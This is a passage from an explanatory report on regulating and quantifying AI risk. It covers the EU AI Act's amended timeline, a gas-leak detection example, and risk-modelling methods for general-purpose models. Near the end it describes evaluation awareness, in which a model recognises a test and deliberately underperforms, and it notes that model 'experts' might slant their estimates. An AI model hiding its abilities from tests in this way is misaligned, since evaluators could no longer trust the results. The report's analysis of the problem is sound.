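The disadvantage is that a category doesn't reflect how well anyone understands a particular system. The AI tested on 1,000 real leaks and the one tested on 20 simulated ones have the same purpose, so they belong in the same category. Any difference between them would emerge only later, when the suppliers showed how they had met the requirements.

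### Delays and a narrower definition

Most of those requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
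|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

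Under the original schedule, everything would have applied by August 2027. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. If a supplier follows such a standard, its system is legally presumed to comply, so without the standards suppliers have a much harder time knowing what is enough.

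Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus has only delayed the requirements, with changes "more cosmetic than real". This seems right about the postponed dates, which don't settle whether the requirements are too heavy. But at least one change could affect which systems count as high-risk.

The change concerns the term "safety component". In the explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers write that a system has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to assist users, optimise performance or automate tasks do not qualify. Before the change, Lootz and colleagues (2025) expected AI in the offshore industry to count as high-risk because energy is critical infrastructure. Much of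 that AI gives advice or optimises production, so this classification is now less certain.

The gas-warning AI should still qualify, because its purpose is to prevent fires. An AI that optimises drilling is harder to classify, because it has no safety function under the new wording, but the amended definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A supplier might argue that a drilling optimiser only gives advice, and a regulator might reply that bad advice could cause a blowout, which is the "small step" that worries Husebø.

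Suppliers also have some influence over the category, because they determine what their product is for. But the Act also takes into account the instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a supplier who advertises an AI as protection against fires could not easily tell the regulator that it is a convenience feature.

The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, a duty that matters for human oversight. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Havtil, by contrast, applies its ordinary requirement for training and drills to everyone who uses AI offshore.

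### Can a supplier measure the risk?

Once the high-risk requirements apply, suppliers will have to assess risks that the Act defines in terms of probability, but it is doubtful that they can. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk, but only one of the 21 hiring metrics that Wilson and colleagues checked qualified as a probability. Software failures are no easier to measure, especially if the software can mask its own errors, which Jackson and colleagues warn is true of large language models.

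The AI Act can still work despite this. Engineers who follow safety standards for ordinary software don't calculate the probability of failure either. They follow a strict development process and then treat the remaining probability as negligible. Markussen and colleagues admit that this simplification is open to criticism, but engineers have found nothing better. The Act could work in a similar way, with most of the protection coming from testing, documentation and oversight.

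The greater danger is that a supplier writes only "low probability, moderate severity". The definition gives the supplier no reason to add that the estimate comes from 20 simulated leaks. The EU could fix this without changing the law, because most of the standards are still under development. The standards could require suppliers to grade the strength of their knowledge and list their critical assumptions, as the new NORSOK Z-013 does.

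### The same AI under both sets of rules

The table compares how the two sets of rules would handle some problems if the AI Act's high-risk requirements already applied. Norway is not in the EU, but Markussen and colleagues advise companies whose infrastructure is critical to the EU's gas supply to prepare for the Act.

| Problem | Norway's petroleum rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has tested the gas-warning AI on only 20 leaks | The company must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty | The category is the same as for a well-tested AI, but the supplier must still meet the requirements |
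| Operators stop trusting the alarms | The company should test people and AI together, and must hold drills | The supplier must make human oversight possible |
| The supplier updates the AI | The company must monitor and maintain the AI throughout its life | The system needs a new assessment if the change is substantial |
| The company's hiring software discriminates | Outside the rules on major accidents | High-risk |
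| The AI misses a leak that does not ignite | The company reports the leak, but has no criteria for reporting the AI's part in it | Probably not a "serious incident" |

Norway's rules focus more on the particular installation than the Act does, but they depend heavily on companies doing the work, and Havtil's audits suggest that some do not. The Act covers far more industries and puts duties directly on suppliers, who often know things that a buyer cannot find out. It is weaker where the danger comes from how one workplace uses an otherwise good product, although its definition of foreseeable misuse does include ordinary human behaviour and interaction with other AI systems.

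Nobody has yet shown that either set of rules reduces accidents involving AI. Norway has no AI incidents on record, and the EU's main requirements have not started to apply. Better reporting would help, but the Act sets a high threshold for what counts as a serious incident. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights.

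With 100 platforms like the one in the example, the AIs would miss about one leak a year, but only one missed leak every ten years would lead to a fire. A regulator who heard only about the fires might take decades to notice that the miss rate had doubled. About two thirds of the fires would follow correct AI warnings that operators failed to act on. A supplier could say that the AI had not malfunctioned in those cases, although its earlier false alarms might be why operators didn't believe it. The Act includes incidents that lead to harm "indirectly", so a regulator could still require a report, but it is not yet clear whether regulators will.

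## Can the risks of general-purpose AI be estimated?

The gas-warning AI does one job in one place. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build it into many different systems. Its developer cannot know most of these uses in advance, but the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, explains that signatories commit to modeling and estimating "systemic" risks with "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define these methods and nobody has agreed on what they are.

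*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lists the systemic risks in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage such risks.

### Why the classical method fits poorly

Probabilistic risk assessment works best on a system with known parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a power grid. An engineer can list its generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each one fails and combine the figures. A neural network has no comparable parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers grow such models from data and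 computing power, and have no complete blueprint of how they work. Uncertainty about AI is therefore largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from incomplete knowledge.

AI can also do harm without failing. A model that helps a fraudster write a convincing message is working well, so a list of failures would leave out that harm. Developers also keep changing their models, so a failure rate measured in the spring may be wrong by the autumn. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

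These difficulties are partly a matter of degree. The Reactor Safety Study could not list every possible accident either, and human operators also change how they work. But its analysts studied one main kind of disaster at plants whose design stayed mostly the same. Researchers have proposed three ways to adapt risk assessment to general-purpose AI, which could cause many kinds of harm and whose design keeps changing.

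### PRA for AI: broad but coarse

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can hold a phone conversation in a cloned voice. Fraudsters might use it to pose as a company's director and ask the accounts department for an urgent transfer.

In PRA for AI, a method developed by Wisakanto and colleagues, the assessor starts with four categories of "aspects" instead of a list of parts. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as hold a conversation. Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as how companies approve payments. Affordances are what it has access to, such as a phone line. Impact domains are where harm could occur, such as company finances or public trust in phone calls.

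The assessor imagines each aspect in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. For example, a model with only ordinary knowledge of payments might become much more dangerous once someone connects it to thousands of phone lines. The assessor also considers harm from competence, as when a model carries out a fraud, and from incompetence, as when a bank's AI assistant misreads a rule and approves a false request.

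Next, the assessor traces the steps from the model to the harm, and works backwards from the harm to check for other routes. Each scenario then gets a severity level and a likelihood band. Murray and colleagues give the formula that the method suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the assessor can say only that each of these probabilities is between 0.1 and 1, their product could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1, so Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that cover orders of magnitude. The assessor records the assumptions and uncertainties at each step, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

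Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This choice is sensible for finding neglected risks but less suitable for judging safeguards, because a safeguard that prevented 80% of frauds might leave the risk in the same tenfold band. The categories also overlap on purpose, so adding up their risks would count some harms twice.

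### Scenario-based estimation

SaferAI, a research organisation, goes deeper into fewer scenarios. Its method has six steps, which the table applies to the fraud example.

| Step | In the fraud example |
|---|---|
| Choose scenarios by attacker, target and method | Organised fraudsters call medium-sized companies with a cloned voice |
| Break each scenario into factors | Number of fraudsters, attempts by each, chance of success, loss per success |
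| Estimate the risk without AI | Losses from human callers who pose as directors |
| Choose indicators of AI ability | Scores on a test of persuasive conversation |
| Ask experts how each factor changes with the score | "If a model passes this test, how many attempts will succeed?" |
| Combine the estimates | A simulation of yearly losses |

An attack has several steps, so its chance of success is often itself the product of the chances of each step. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, 35% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each step to 95%, 60% succeed. Experts who slightly overestimate the chance of every step will therefore greatly overestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

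In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to state espionage. For one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates of how risk factors would change if an AI could solve particular hacking tasks. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons and made a second round of estimates.

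The researchers turned these answers into probability distributions and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for all the factors and calculates the loss each time. Each draw used only one expert's answers, so that a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates were not mixed with those of more optimistic experts.

Asking people for estimates in all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI.

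The apparent decreases in the other two deserve little weight. The language model sometimes gave a narrower range than the original estimate without AI, which removed the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to these narrower ranges and partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

For the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. The human answers also had problems. For example, one expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the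 second figure.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the gap between humans and the language model is enough to justify that advice. The figures for "current" AI are also more than a year old. The study's more useful finding is that no single factor dominated the uncertainty. Better data on attack success alone, for example, would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

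### What a wide range can decide

Suppose fraudsters use the voice model in 50 to 800 attempts a year, 1% to 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The lowest expected yearly loss is 50 × 1% × $1 million = $0.5 million. The highest is 800 × 10% × $1 million = $80 million, or 160 times as much.

Such a range looks useless, but it can settle some decisions. Consider three safeguards that would each halve the losses:

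- One that costs $200,000 a year is worth buying, because it saves at least $250,000.
- One that costs $50 million is not, because it saves at most $40 million.
- One that costs $5 million pays for itself only if losses would exceed $10 million, so the company needs to know more.

The number of attempts most deserves study because it varies more than the success rate, by a factor of 16 rather than ten. Knowing it could also settle the third decision. With fewer than 100 attempts, losses would stay below $10 million at any success rate in the range, but with 800, they would exceed $10 million unless the success rate was below 1.25%.

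The success rate may be easier to study than the number of attempts. The developer could measure the success rate by staging calls to volunteer companies, but it can learn the number of attempts only from what victims and police report. If 15 of 500 staged calls succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 1.8% to 4.9%, and the range of losses would shrink to between $0.9 million and $39 million.

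The $1 million average loss is also an assumption. If it could be anywhere from $100,000 to $3 million, a 30-fold range, it would deserve study before the other two.

A simulation can understate the range of losses if it varies related inputs independently. Suppose every doubling within each input's range is equally likely. If the number of attempts and the success rate vary independently, 90% of simulated losses fall between $1.1 million and $36 million. But a more convincing voice would probably attract more fraudsters and fool more victims. If the two inputs rise and fall together perfectly, the 90% range is $0.6 million to $62 million.

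The difference matters if a regulator sets a limit. Suppose the regulator allows at most a 5% chance of losses above $50 million a year. The model passes if the inputs are independent, because the chance is about 2%, but fails if they move together, because the chance is about 9%. The original ranges do not specify whether the inputs are independent.

### Thresholds without probabilities

Most AI developers base their own limits on what a model can do, not on an estimate of its risk. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which require the company to add safeguards or hold back the release if a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

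Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise the thresholds for cyberattacks, many of which depend on vague words such as Microsoft's "meaningful uplift". Some are more precise. Magic, a small developer, set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure for unknown reasons.

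Jackson and colleagues also object to comparing each new model with earlier AI instead of with a world without AI. If each model is allowed to add 10% to the risk from the previous one, ten new models can raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level, even though no single increase seemed alarming.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

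No framework stated how high a probability of harm the company would accept at a given severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify an acceptable probability. California's law on advanced AI has a similar gap. It covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues. In the fraud example, this is like specifying a $50 million loss without saying whether the acceptable chance of it is 2% or 9%.

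There is reason for some caution about the overall scores. The assessors work at SaferAI, whose own method supplies what the frameworks lack, and SaferAI helped to write the third-placed framework, from the company G42. The scores cover what companies have promised in published documents, not what they do, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that was assessed. But anyone can confirm that the probabilities are missing by reading the frameworks, and that finding does not depend on how the assessors weighted the scores.

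### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no thresholds with Bayesian networks. Each node represents something uncertain, such as a model's ability or the quality of a company's defences, and each arrow shows that one node affects the probabilities of another. Analysts set the starting probabilities using tests, past incidents and expert opinion, then update the whole network when new evidence arrives.

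A network with only one arrow is enough to show the calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the voice model can keep up a convincing conversation. If it can, 10% of frauds succeed, and otherwise 1% do. The expected success rate is

(0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 1%) = 3.7%

With 200 attempts a year, the expected loss is $7.4 million. The developer now tests the model. A model with the ability would pass 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability becomes

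(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 66%

The expected success rate rises to 6.9% and the expected loss to $13.9 million. If the developer had set a threshold of $10 million, this result would trigger more safeguards. Analysts can also reason backwards from an outcome. If a fraud succeeded before any test, the chance that the model had the ability would rise from 30% to 81%.

A realistic network needs far more numbers. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they have trouble representing feedback, such as when a company trains its staff after a fraud and the fraudsters then change their script. Analysts in other fields have used the networks where accidents are rare, for example to study ship collisions and chains of explosions at chemical plants.

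Jackson and colleagues use phishing as a case study for their approach, but do not propose a definitive threshold. They accept that nobody can determine from statistics which risks are intolerable, because that is a choice for society.

The three methods overlap. SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, and Wisakanto and colleagues' broad search could supply scenarios for either of the other two methods.

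| Method | Main inputs | Treatment of uncertainty | Result | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | A taxonomy of AI aspects, tests and assessors' judgement | Wide bands and written assumptions | A report card | Finding neglected risks |
| Scenario-based estimation | Attack data, test scores and expert estimates | Ranges combined by simulation | A distribution of yearly losses | Comparing safeguards in a known scenario |
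| Bayesian network | Tests, incidents and expert opinion | Probabilities updated with evidence | The chance of crossing a threshold | Following a risk as evidence changes |

### What 22 experts left open

In a workshop report, Jackson and colleagues draw on a 2026 meeting of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They sort the open questions into five groups.

| Group | Examples of open questions |
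|---|---|
| Structure | Which kind of diagram suits which risk? How should analysts treat inputs that move together? |
| Scope and detail | How many scenarios are enough? When does more detail make an estimate worse? |
| Evidence | How should analysts combine tests, incidents and opinions? Can language models stand in for experts? |
| Validation | How can anyone check an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened? |
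| Governance | Who should build, audit and update the risk models, and who should see them? |

Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. But modelling the dependencies quickly becomes demanding, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Some participants doubted that extra complexity was worthwhile with such poor data, and the report warns that fine detail can give "a false sense of accuracy".

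Participants came closer to agreement on using several risk models instead of one, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly loss from voice fraud but both rank staff training above voice filters, which would be enough for a company deciding what to buy first. The shared ranking is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or test scores.

They also generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update in addition to scheduled updates. The report recommends independent evaluators, because an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. It also supports legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before they have fixed it.

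Language models used as experts may share the blind spots of the system under assessment, because they are the same kind of system. A more capable model might also detect the purpose of the assessment and slant its answers. Human forecasters are slower but do not have this conflict of interest.

### How strong is the knowledge?

Estimates of catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI have trouble with all four of Flage and Aven's criteria: understanding, assumptions, data and expert agreement.

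MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, illustrates the reliance on opinion. Assuming no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, their average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. According to the paper, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks.

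These figures are evidence of serious concern, but they are hard to interpret as measurements. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Losses of $100 billion are much easier to imagine than a million deaths. A few very worried experts can also raise an average considerably.

It is also unclear how the risks combine. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance could be as low as 10%. The categories clearly overlap. For example, dangerous capabilities could lead to cyberattacks. The survey therefore gives little idea of the total risk, although it helps show which risks worry experts most.

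Incident data could eventually correct these opinions but are sparse. Workshop participants pointed out that incident reports often omit which tools the attackers used, and that software vulnerability databases typically do not record whether AI played a part. Estimates of damage from the same kind of attack vary widely between sources. As more attackers use AI without anyone noticing, researchers will also lose a baseline of attacks that did not involve it.

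Controlled experiments can fill part of this gap. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with an AI and another without it. The study could check one input to the risk estimate, such as how much a model helps a novice hacker, but not the predicted yearly loss.

A further weakness of testing the model itself is evaluation awareness, a concern among workshop participants. The model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In the voice example, failing the test would normally reduce the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 5%, and the expected loss from $7.4 million to $2.9 million. But suppose that a model with the ability often recognises the test and holds back, so that it passes only 30% of the time instead of 90%. A failure then reduces the chance only to 27% and the expected loss to $6.9 million, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

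An analyst should therefore report how likely the model is to have recognised the test. If this likelihood is unknown, the analyst can calculate the result twice, once assuming the model recognised the test and once assuming it did not, and give the range, as with an interval probability. Repeating the same test would not resolve the uncertainty, because the model could hold back every time.

### Do numbers mislead?

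Leveson would leave likelihoods out, as Carlucci and colleagues did for loss of control over AI. The fraud example supports their caution, because a hidden assumption about two inputs changed the chance from 2% to 9%. A manager who saw only "2%" would have no reason to ask about that assumption. Precise figures can also draw attention to the harms that are easiest to count, such as stolen money, and away from harms that are harder to count, such as lost trust.

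Stelling and colleagues reply that companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. If a company doesn't state its limit, outsiders have to infer it from the safeguards the company chose, and may not notice if the company loosens it. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that vague predictions are harder to prove wrong. Almost any outcome fits a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage, but a forecast of a tenfold increase looks wrong if recorded losses barely change. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot help anyone weigh a risk against its costs and benefits.

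The second group is right that leaving out the number does not remove the judgement, but publishing a number exposes the judgement only if the assumptions are published with it. Also reporting the strength of knowledge, as Aven recommends, partly addresses both sides' complaints. It would have required the analyst to mention that the voice model result depended on the inputs being independent, though the regulator would still have had to decide whether to allow the model.

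The choice also depends on the decision being made. A rough estimate can be enough to choose between safeguards or to decide what to measure next, but showing that a catastrophic risk is below a limit is much harder. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues found that aviation, nuclear power and three other industries all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet offer comparable guarantees because they do not understand their models well enough to prove what the models will never do.

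The workshop report suggests that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. If the listed scenarios alone put the risk above a limit, and the inputs are sound, the developer has good reason to delay the release. With an estimate below the limit, the developer still has to judge how much risk comes from unlisted scenarios.
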